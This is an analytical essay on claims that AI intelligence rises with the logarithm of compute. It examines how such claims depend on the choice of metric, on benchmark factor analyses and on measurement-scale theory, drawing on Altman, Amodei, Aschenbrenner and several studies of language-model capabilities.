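# Measuring "intelligence" in claims about AI scaling: what a claim of logarithmic returns has to specify

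## What the claim says

The claim of logarithmic returns is that a model's intelligence grows with the logarithm of the resources used to build it. Each tenfold increase in resources therefore adds the same amount of intelligence. People in the industry use the claim to explain why models have improved steadily for years while the cost of each improvement keeps multiplying. Although the claim is stated mathematically, it has no definite meaning until someone decides how to measure intelligence.

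The models are mostly large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions, write prose and produce computer code. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses on a task, and it rises when the model reasons at length or makes several attempts. Researchers usually test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and report the percentage it solves. Performance measured this way is the model's capability. The claims use the broader, vaguer word "intelligence".

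### Altman's three observations

The best-known version comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. In a blog post of 9 February 2025, *Three Observations*, he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. He added that spending arbitrary amounts of money appears to bring "continuous and predictable gains", and that the scaling laws predicting these gains are accurate over many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

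Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to training runs of different sizes to estimate how a larger run will turn out. The classic ones concern prediction loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. They are good evidence that loss falls predictably with scale, but Altman gives no argument for the further step of treating that improvement as a gain in intelligence.

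His second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. His third is that "the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature." He concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

The investment case depends on the third observation, because the first alone is discouraging: every further step costs ten times as much as the last. *Intelligence = log(Compute)*, a blog post by the pseudonymous "just a tourist", answers this with a toy equation. If value grows exponentially with intelligence, and intelligence grows with the logarithm of compute, the two functions cancel and value grows in proportion to compute. This result depends on the constants, as the blogger concedes. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds one unit of intelligence. If each unit doubles the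 value of the model, the developer pays ten times as much for twice the value. If each unit multiplies the value by ten, value just keeps pace with compute. "Super-exponential" growth is a stronger claim than either case requires. It means that the multiplier itself keeps growing from one unit to the next, and once it passes ten, value grows faster than the cost of the compute. Whether value grows in any of these ways is a separate question from whether returns are logarithmic, but both claims assume that intelligence can be measured in units.

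Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, repeated Altman's formula in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Satya Nadella* as the way "Sam and others describe it", and inferred that whoever can do lots of compute will be a big winner. In the Latent Space podcast episode *Satya Nadella* (2026), he still said that "intelligence is log of compute kind of works", but he called this a crude way of putting it and added that the industry had underestimated how hard it is to turn benchmark results into value for customers. In both interviews his version of the formula included only compute, whereas Altman had listed three resources.

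### Logarithmic returns in numbers

Write M for the metric, whatever it is, and R for the amount of the resource. Logarithmic returns then mean

M = a + b · log₁₀(R)

where b is the gain from each tenfold increase and a fixes the starting point. With b = 1, a tenfold increase adds one unit, a hundredfold increase adds two and a thousandfold increase adds three. The base of the logarithm is a matter of convenience, since switching from tenfold steps to doublings only changes the number b.

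Altman's "roughly equals" makes sense only with the two constants. Without them, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would have an intelligence of 25 and a model trained with 10²¹ FLOP would have an intelligence of 21, so ten thousand times the compute would make a model 19 per cent more intelligent. Nobody means that, and the percentage depends on the unit of compute. If compute is counted in trillions of FLOP, the same two models score 13 and 9, a lead of 44 per cent. The claim is about the gap between the scores, which is four in both cases.

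A functional form is the shape of the curve that links resources to the metric. The table compares the logarithmic form with three others, using invented numbers.

| Resources | Linear | Logarithmic | Power law | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 2.0 | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 3 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 7.9 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5 | 15.8 | 98.8% |

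Under linear returns, ten times the resources buy ten times the result. Under a power law, each tenfold increase multiplies the result by a fixed factor; the exponent in the table is 0.3, which makes that factor about two. Logarithmic returns add a fixed amount where the power law multiplies by one. The S-curve creeps upward, climbs steeply and then flattens under a ceiling, as a percentage has to. (In the table, each tenfold increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by nine.)

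These forms are easy to confuse over a short range. The logarithmic and power-law columns agree to the first decimal in the first two rows but differ widely by the fifth. The S-curve rises by 40 points at each step in its middle, from 10 to 50 to 90 per cent, so an observer who saw only those three rows would report logarithmic returns.

The choice of axes causes a related confusion, because logarithmic returns and power laws can both appear as straight lines. A logarithmic return is straight when only the resource axis is logarithmic, while a power law is straight when the metric axis is logarithmic too. In a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that benchmark performance scales as consistently as prediction loss, and that it is "usually just a matter of finding the right log-log graph". A straight line on a log-log graph is evidence of a regular trend, but that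 trend is a power law in whatever the vertical axis shows. Choosing the axes after seeing the data can also make many curves look straight.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, specified the terms of a logarithmic return in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He supposed that a model costing $1 million might solve 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent, and a $100 million model 60 per cent. The metric is the percentage of tasks solved, the resource is dollars, and b is 20 percentage points. The figures are illustrative and he offers no data for them, but a reader can calculate what they imply. The first 20-point gain costs an extra $9 million and the next an extra $90 million. Two more tenfold increases in spending would bring the model to 100 per cent at $10 billion, where the formula has to stop because a model can't solve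 more than all of the tasks.

Amodei's numbers also help in evaluating Nadella's inference about big winners. On a logarithmic curve, a company with ten times its rival's compute is one step ahead, whether the two are spending millions or billions. That lead could be decisive or negligible, depending on how much difference one step makes, which can't be determined from the logarithmic relationship alone.

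### Why "linear progress" can be the same claim

People who call AI progress linear and people who call it logarithmic are often describing the same trend, plotted against time in the first case and against resources in the second. If resources grow exponentially, multiplying by the same factor g every year, the metric follows a straight line over time. It rises by b · log₁₀(g) each year, where b is the gain from a tenfold increase in resources.

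Aschenbrenner estimates that frontier training compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of roughly 3.2. With b = 1, this adds half a unit a year. The blogger "just a tourist" cites an estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI that compute grows four to five times a year, which would add 0.6 to 0.7 of a unit.

Logarithmic returns to spending produce steady progress over time only if spending keeps multiplying. If spending grows by a fixed amount each year, progress slows even though the returns are still logarithmic. Suppose a metric gains one unit each time the budget grows tenfold, and a developer starts with a budget of 10 and raises it by 10 every year. The first unit takes nine years, when the budget reaches 100. The next requires a budget of 1,000, which takes another ninety years.

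A straight line over time is also weak evidence for logarithmic returns, because methods improve from year to year as well as spending changing. Amodei calls these improvements compute multipliers. With a multiplier of two, the developer reaches 40 per cent of the coding tasks for $5 million instead of $10 million. He guesses that such improvements now amount to about a factor of four a year. On his own illustrative curve, that would add 12 points a year to the score of a developer whose budget never grew. A plot of that developer's scores by year would show steady progress but provide no information about returns to spending.

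### Aschenbrenner's school grades

Eight months before Altman's post, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar claim in terms of schooling. He compared OpenAI's language model GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary schooler, and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high schooler. He based the comparison on what impressed people about each model at the time. GPT-2 could put together a few plausible sentences but had trouble counting to five, and GPT-4 outscored most high-school students on the exams they take. He then plotted the models against effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, and extended the line. He argued that another 100,000-fold increase in effective compute over the four years after GPT-4 should bring another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

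He does not use the word "logarithmic", but he describes logarithmic returns, in which equal multiplications give equal jumps. He also admits that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed", and calls the extrapolation rough and qualitative. Even with these caveats, the forecast still depends on the jumps having a size.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a high schooler. It cites Epoch AI estimates that training compute rose by about two orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-3 (4 × 10²¹ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP), and by 1.5 to 2 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If each school stage counts as one step, two similar multiplications of compute produced two equal steps, and the returns look logarithmic. If the steps are measured in years of age instead, with the three children aged 4, 8 and 16, the second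 step is twice the first for about the same multiplication of compute, so the returns are better than logarithmic.

Changing the resource can change the result, just as changing the metric can. Aschenbrenner credits better algorithms with another one to two orders of magnitude of effective compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He describes GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up GPT-2, so nearly all of that gain falls between GPT-3 and GPT-4, bringing the total for that step to somewhere between 2.5 and 4 orders of magnitude. For the same three models, returns are now below logarithmic when measured in school stages but close to logarithmic again when measured in years of age.

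Amodei uses a similar measure when he says that another factor of ten may correspond to the difference between undergraduate and PhD skill. It is unclear whether this rate is faster than Aschenbrenner's two orders of magnitude per stage of school, because neither of them says how the gap between a bachelor's degree and a doctorate compares with the gap between preschool and elementary school.

### What the sentence leaves open

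Altman's sentence does not specify a metric for intelligence. He calls artificial general intelligence (AGI) "weakly defined" and offers a working description of it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. But he gives no scale with units for measuring how much more intelligent one model is than another. Without such a scale, the quantity that is supposed to equal the log is undefined.

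The claim also doesn't specify how to measure resources. Altman lists three of them under a single logarithm, and a tenfold increase could mean ten times as much of each, ten times the total cost, or ten times the compute with the data unchanged. All three could be measured in money, but the amount of computation a dollar buys keeps changing, and estimates of how fast differ. Altman says the price per token (the small chunk of text in which developers bill for use) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, its successor of mid-2024. Aschenbrenner, using OpenAI's prices, says the move to GPT-4o cut the price sixfold for input text and fourfold for output text. On a logarithmic axis where each step is a factor of ten, Altman's figure spans more than two steps, while both of Aschenbrenner's span less than one.

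A claim of logarithmic returns also has to specify the range over which the relation should hold. Altman's "arbitrary amounts of money" suggests that the range has no upper limit. Aschenbrenner, though not a sceptic about scaling, thought there might be a limit because developers were running out of internet text to train on. He cites research in which repeating the same data stopped helping after about sixteen passes. He expected new training methods to overcome the shortage, but wrote that without them progress would level off however much the companies invested.

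## Whether intelligence is one quantity

A formula such as M = a + b · log₁₀(R) assigns one number to each model. It therefore assumes that AI systems can be placed in a single ranking by intelligence, where any two models are either tied or one is above the other. Without that ranking, there are no gaps between models for a logarithm to describe. Whether the ranking exists depends partly on how intelligence is defined, and different definitions sometimes rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

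### Three conceptions of intelligence

On one conception, intelligence is success across many different environments. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave this idea a mathematical form in 2007 and called it universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over all environments μ that a computer program could generate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

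The formula gives each agent one number and so, in principle, puts all agents in a single order, but in practice nobody can calculate that number. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) points out that no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity or even approximates it within a fixed error. The complexity also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most a constant, but Gurevich shows that the constant can be arbitrarily large. If a new language cuts an environment's description from 100 bits to 10, the weight of that environment grows by a factor of 2⁹⁰, and agents that do well in it move up the order.

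*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. Chollet argues that success at a task shows skill, which a developer can produce with training data and built-in knowledge. His measure of intelligence accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience.

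Gurevich accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that it is all of intelligence. He also objects to Chollet's measure of how hard it is to generalise, a ratio of two Kolmogorov complexities, because the ratio depends on the language used to describe the task. If the complexities are 1 and 100 bits in one language, the ratio is a hundredth and the task looks easy. Switching to a language that adds a million bits to both makes the ratio almost exactly one, so the same task looks about as hard as possible.

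The two conceptions can rank the same systems differently. Suppose two systems play the same game, started with the same built-in knowledge and perform identically at every other task. System A has practised on a billion matches and wins 90 per cent of its games, while System B has practised on a thousand and wins 60 per cent. Universal intelligence ranks A higher, because its formula includes rewards but not the practice needed to earn them. Chollet's definition ranks B higher, because B reached two-thirds of A's win rate with a millionth of the practice.

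Altman lists data among the resources that determine a model's intelligence. Chollet treats data as experience, and considers a system less intelligent if it needs more experience to reach the same skill. A larger training run could therefore raise a model's scores while its intelligence, in Chollet's sense, stayed the same or fell. People who say that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources must mean something closer to accumulated skill.

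The third conception comes from the psychology of human testing. Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general ability, g, to explain this. Researchers can apply the same approach to AI by testing whether one underlying dimension accounts for most of the differences in models' existing scores. This requires no prior list of environments and no measure of learning.

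### Extracting a common factor

The calculation starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers rescale every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so no benchmark dominates because of its units. They then correlate each pair of columns across the models. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise in exact proportion, and 0 means no linear relation.

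Next they find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. This sum is the first principal component, and a model's value on it serves as its general score. After rescaling, each benchmark has a variance (a measure of how much scores differ) of one, so the total variance equals the number of benchmarks. Dividing the component's variance by that number gives the component's share of the total variance.

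The first component's share of the variance is hard to interpret without knowing how many benchmarks went into it. If five benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.8, the first component has a variance of 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, which is 84 per cent of the total of 5. It would still have 20 per cent if the five were uncorrelated.

Factor analysis, a related method, sets aside the variance unique to each benchmark and identifies dimensions in the variance the benchmarks share. Studies often report its results as percentages of this shared variance, which are not directly comparable with percentages of total variance.

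### Studies of language models

Ilić and Gignac (2023) ran the largest of the studies compared here, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. All 66 correlations among their twelve tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests.

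Some of that strength probably comes from the choice of tests. Nine of the twelve used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice collection covering many school and professional subjects. Three of those nine, all on specialised knowledge, correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically one test. None of the twelve measured spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed. A general factor alone fitted the data poorly, so Ilić and Gignac added a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. They leave open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, a distinction close to Chollet's.

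*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models and found three factors rather than one: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension correlated at only 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026).

Three studies from 2026 found a stronger leading dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used scores from Artificial Analysis, an organisation that tests models and publishes a composite index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. For *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu used a later set of scores from the same source, including four benchmarks meant to represent paid professional work or multi-step tool use. For *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer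 collected scores from developers' reports and outside evaluations.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the leading dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% of total variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% of total variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of total variance |

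The rising percentages do not form a trend, because the studies differ in models, tests and methods. Krakauer's 90 per cent comes from just five benchmarks and from models ranging from Llama 2, released in 2023, to the reasoning models of late 2024 and after. Zhu's 96 entries include the same model at different reasoning settings. The shares may also be high because many benchmarks measure the same thing, a possibility raised in the neuropsychological study itself.

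The number of factors an analysis finds depends on its rule for when to stop extracting them. Zhu found one factor using a strict rule that keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data would produce. Zhu reports that Maimon and colleagues (2026) used looser rules and found eight factors in 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Zhu also reports that Ruan and colleagues (2024) used several components as coordinates of a "capability space" to predict performance, including on tasks where a model acts over many steps.

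Predicting benchmark scores is a more practical way to test how much a single number misses. Zhu withheld each of the four work-related benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the others explained 77 per cent of the variance, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The three factors did better than the average with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. A single number therefore explains most of the variation in these scores, although it probably leaves something out.

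Two of the studies also measured how their factors relate to model size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values inside its network. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off until about 20 billion and then climbed gradually from 30 to 80 billion. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count. Both results are compatible with logarithmic returns but also with many other curves that flatten, and parameter count is only one of the resources in the claim.

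### Models that improve at everything at once

A strong common factor can appear even when the abilities behind it are unrelated. Suppose developers release four models a year for three years and test them on two skills. Each year, the four models score 5 points above or below that year's average on each skill, in all four combinations, so the correlation within a year is zero. The yearly average on both skills rises from 20 to 40 to 60. Across all twelve models, the correlation is then 0.91, and the first component takes 96 per cent of the variance, almost all of which comes from the developers' general progress.

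Krakauer recognises this problem in his own data, where "early models are bad at everything; late models are good at everything". Zhu tried to measure it and found that a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in its score on the leading factor. When Zhu removed the part of each benchmark's scores that release date could predict, the leading factor's share of shared variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. With so few models, this fall of 14.9 points is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. When Zhu kept only one entry per underlying model, the fall was 24.1 points.

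Kearns made a similar adjustment for scale on an older leaderboard, removing the part of each score that a scaling law predicts. Zhu reports that the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. A good deal of common variation remained in both studies, so neither progress over time nor scale alone seems to explain all of it. But adjusting for release date doesn't remove differences in budget between models released in the same month, and a well-funded developer can improve a model at every task.

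If the correlations came only from such broad improvement, they should weaken when developers concentrate on particular skills. Krakauer found tentative evidence of this. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. He suggests that performance in mathematics was becoming less closely tied to recall of knowledge. However, the second figure comes from four models, and scores near the ceiling of the older tests could also have weakened the correlations.

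Even a factor that survived every adjustment need not be a single capacity inside the models. Krakauer gives two explanations from human psychology that accept the correlation between test scores but don't attribute it to a single cause. In Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory, scores correlate because each test draws on many small processes, some of which are shared with other tests. In mutualism, they correlate because abilities that start out separate help one another develop. Other explanations are possible for language models, such as training on much the same internet text.

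If growing compute is a common cause of gains across benchmarks, that would explain why one number can summarise progress. It would also make a plot of that number against compute less informative for the scaling claim, because compute would be part of the reason the benchmark scores rose together.

### Uneven abilities and the problem of weights

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject what they call the linear model of intelligence, the idea that intelligence can be ranked along a single line from less to more. "Linear" here describes the ranking, not the speed of progress. They note that an exponential growth curve for intelligence presupposes such a ranking, since otherwise there is nothing to plot on the vertical axis. The same is true of a logarithmic curve.

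Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and general intelligence as having that capacity across a broad range of goals and environments. Legg and Hutter start from a similar definition, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw the opposite conclusion. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and a system may be good at some and bad at others. To combine these strengths and weaknesses into one number, someone has to divide tasks into types, decide how much each type counts and choose a rule for combining the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that every such choice is arbitrary. If one scheme gives a system a score of 3.56, another scheme that is about as plausible will give a very different score.

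Researchers could try to measure intelligence directly if a single general capacity underlay performance on every task, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a capacity exists. They say that recognising objects in a cluttered scene, grasping with five fingers and solving verbal puzzles all take intelligence, but that there is no clear reason to treat them as one thing. IQ scores may correlate with wider abilities in humans, but this correlation does not carry over to a language model that does well on an IQ test.

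On one view, AI is likely to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks, worse than most people at others, and prone to surprising errors even where it excels. An image classifier might identify objects reliably under many conditions and still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. If intelligence were measured on a single scale, that error would place the classifier far below humans. On the strange-intelligence view, the error reveals a blind spot, as optical illusions do in people, and is weak evidence about the system's other abilities.

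The argument about weights is persuasive against any claim to have found the one correct scale, and it also applies to universal intelligence, where the choice of programming language sets the weights. But changing the weights does not always change the ranking. For example, suppose three systems are tested on two skills, and the first scores 80 and 60, the second 50 and 40, and the third 40 and 90. The first system beats the second under any positive weights. It beats the third by 70 to 65 if the skills count equally, but loses by 67 to 73 if the second skill counts double. Systems with uneven profiles can therefore have a partial order, in which some pairs have a definite ranking and others do not.

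The number of pairs in each group is an empirical question. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that correlations between abilities are weak. The correlations are strong on the benchmarks in the studies above, but those benchmarks consist mostly of text, mathematics and programming, so we can learn little from them about vision or grasping.

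### Intelligence as a bundle of correlations

In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander defended the everyday notion of intelligence against the charge that arguments about rapidly self-improving AI treat it as a kind of ideal essence. He replied that most concepts are just useful bundles of correlations. Saying that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping and countless other things. People use one word for all of these because the results nearly always go together.

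Strength can be a useful concept without being a single thing. Alexander attributes the correlation between arm and leg strength to health, hormones and exercise. He also accepts that the concept doesn't settle close cases. If Tyson is the better boxer and Arnold Schwarzenegger can lift more, there is no objective answer to which of them is stronger. If arm strength, grip strength and success in fights turned out to be unrelated, it would be fair to stop using the word.

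Alexander thinks intelligence passes this test. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, the American college admission exam, correlate at 0.72, about the same as the grip strength of a person's two hands, at 0.76. GPT-4 also beats GPT-2 and GPT-3 on both parts. This comparison has the weakness already described, since the later models had more of everything. That does little to undermine Alexander's argument, because his concept requires only the correlation, and he holds that larger networks with more training data get better at a wide variety of tasks.

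Alexander's position is compatible with much of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's. All three accept that some comparisons of intelligence have no answer. They disagree mainly about whether enough comparisons have answers for the single word "intelligence" to be useful. For language models that are far apart in ability, the evidence favours Alexander's view, at least on the kinds of task that benchmarks cover.

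*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) studied which tasks 20 models choose, and used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to measure their capability. To check that its results did not depend on this index, the paper compared the index with six other measures. The rank correlations, which use only the order of the models, ranged from 0.75 to 0.97.

The six measures amount to fewer than six independent ones. One is the model's release date, and another is a coding index from Artificial Analysis itself. Two are versions of the same rating from LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and one of these gave the lowest correlation. The other two are the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covered 16 of the 20 models, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which covered 15.

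The models' scores on the main index also range from 12 to 57, and such a wide spread makes it easy for different tests to rank them similarly. The scores that Wang and colleagues list give a rank correlation between the coding index and the main index of 0.97 over all 20 models, but only 0.71 among the eight that score 44 or more on the main index. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 leads the company's older o3 by 47 to 38 on the main index but trails it by 35 to 38 on the coding index. Such reversals are common among the leading models, where people most want to know what the latest increase in spending has bought.

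Agreement of this kind is a good reason to say that one model is more capable than another when the two are far apart, whichever of these measures one prefers. It doesn't show that a single ability lies behind the scores or guarantee the same order on untested tasks. It also doesn't establish the distances between models, so two measures can agree on the order and still give returns of different shapes, as with Aschenbrenner's school stages and years of age.

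## What scale a "logarithmic" claim needs

A claim of logarithmic returns concerns how far apart models are as well as how they rank, so it needs a scale on which the size of a difference is meaningful.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The standard classification of scales comes from psychology. In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, and never agreed. One member argued that a law relating the intensity of a sensation to the intensity of its stimulus is meaningless until someone defines what it means to add sensations. The same objection could be raised to a law relating intelligence to compute.

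Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that measurement means assigning numbers to things according to a rule, and that different rules produce different types of scale. He identified the type by asking how far someone could change the numbers and still have them serve their purpose. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) gives the example of length, where inches and centimetres are equally legitimate. Multiplying every length in inches by 2.54 therefore loses nothing. Statisticians call such changes permissible transformations.

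| Scale | Permitted changes to a score x | What carries meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any function that keeps the order | Order | Hardness of minerals by scratching |
| Interval | ax + b, with a above zero | Order and differences | Celsius temperature, calendar dates |
| Ratio | ax, with a above zero | Order, differences and ratios | Length, weight, periods of time |

Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The gap between the first two temperatures equals the gap between the last two on both scales, so that equality doesn't depend on which of the scales we use. Ratios do depend on the scale, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50. It is therefore meaningless to say that 20 degrees Celsius is twice as hot as 10.

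A claim of logarithmic returns, M = a + b · log₁₀(R), needs a ratio scale for the resource R but only an interval scale for the metric M. Stevens allowed logarithms only on ratio scales. Compute in FLOP and spending in dollars both qualify, since changing the unit alters only the constant a. An interval scale is enough for M because replacing M with cM + d gives (ca + d) + cb · log₁₀(R), which is still logarithmic. It is not enough for a power law, because the relationship is no longer a power law after a constant is added to M.

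Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, like the scale of mineral hardness, though he also described them as "ordinal scales which try to approximate interval scales." He did not want to ban averages and other statistics that assume equal intervals, since psychologists had obtained fruitful results with them, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the intervals are unequal.

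AI researchers seldom check which type of scale they have. Perrier (2025) complains in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that AI evaluation rarely engages with measurement theory. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) write in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that researchers often choose a metric because it ranks models accurately, without requiring the size of the scores to mean anything in particular.

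### The argument from relabelling

If a scale of intelligence is only ordinal, a claim of logarithmic returns fails for a simple reason:

1. Scores on an ordinal scale represent only the order of the models. Any monotone transformation, a relabelling that keeps the order, represents them equally well.
2. If one set of scores rises with the logarithm of compute, some monotone transformation makes the scores rise in proportion to compute, and another makes them rise exponentially.
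3. On an ordinal scale, therefore, "logarithmic" describes the labels that someone chose and not the systems.

The table shows how the relabelling works for four models, each trained with twice the compute of the one before.

| Compute | Score M | Relabelled as 2^M | Relabelled again as 2^(2^M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 256 |

Returns are logarithmic in the second column, proportional in the third and exponential in the fourth, but all three columns rank the models identically. Replacing each score M with g(f⁻¹(M)) converts scores that follow any rising curve f(R) into scores that follow any other rising curve g(R). Here f⁻¹(M) is the compute that produced the original score, and g gives the new score for that amount of compute. Measuring Aschenbrenner's three models in years of age instead of school stages is a relabelling of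 this kind.

An ordinal scale can still show that progress has stopped or reversed. If a model trained with more compute ties with or scores below another model, it will do so under every order-preserving transformation of the scores. But an ordinal scale can't establish diminishing returns, because such a transformation can stretch the gaps between higher scores until returns appear to increase.

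The choice of labels also affects whether smaller developers seem to be catching up. Suppose two developers start with equal compute, and one's compute grows fourfold a year while the other's grows tenfold. If the score M is the base-10 logarithm of compute, the gap between them is about 4 units after ten years and 8 after twenty. If each score is relabeled as M/(M + 1), which keeps the order but stays below 1, the gap is about 0.05 after ten years and 0.03 after twenty, and it keeps shrinking.

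Fogelson and colleagues generalize this example. They prove that on any metric with an upper limit, the gap between two such developers eventually closes. If a metric has no upper limit and meets some conditions on how smoothly it grows, the gap closes only if the metric rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. An ordinary logarithm rises faster than that, so on a logarithmic scale the better-funded developer's lead grows forever. They point out that the two kinds of metric may suggest opposite policies, because the most advanced capabilities would stay with a few rich companies if the lead keeps growing, but would spread if the gap closes.

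### Chess ratings and playing strength

Game ratings show that the choice of scale matters even when differences between scores have a precise meaning. The Elo system, which players use in chess and many other games, assigns ratings so that the difference between two players predicts their results. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, give the formula for player A's expected score against player B, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half:

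E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 10/11. If there are no draws, those are odds of 10 to 1. The formula rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a positive number γ for strength and sets the odds equal to the ratio of the two strengths. The Elo rating is the logarithm of strength in other units:

r = 400 · log₁₀(γ)

Adding a constant to every Elo rating, or multiplying every Bradley-Terry strength by the same positive constant, leaves the predictions unchanged. Elo is therefore an interval scale, and Bradley-Terry strength is a ratio scale. Both depend on the assumption that if A beats B at 10 to 1 and B beats C at 10 to 1, then A beats C at 100 to 1. This assumption can fail in a game where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, because no set of ratings would predict those results correctly.

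Suppose a chess engine gains 400 points with each tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute | Elo rating | Strength relative to the first version | Expected score against the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2,400 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 2,800 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 3,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same games, but returns to compute are logarithmic in Elo and proportional in strength, while expected score levels off near its maximum. "Logarithmic in Elo" means that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor. "Chess ability has logarithmic returns" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify which column measures ability.

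Real engines fit both descriptions too. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected the performance and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and of Go programs since 1990. A tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess, based on 31 observations, and 246 points in Go, based on 104. Computing power accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in chess ratings and 49 per cent in Go. The software also improved over the same decades, which probably explains part of these gains.

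Thompson and colleagues conclude that linear improvement requires exponentially more computing power, and they contrast this with the power laws that economists usually assume. For the two games, that contrast comes from the rating scale. A gain of c Elo points per tenfold increase in compute is equivalent to a power law in strength with an exponent of c/400. Both games have exponents of about 0.6, so ten times the compute roughly quadruples a program's strength and gives it an expected score of about 80 per cent against the same program running on the original compute.

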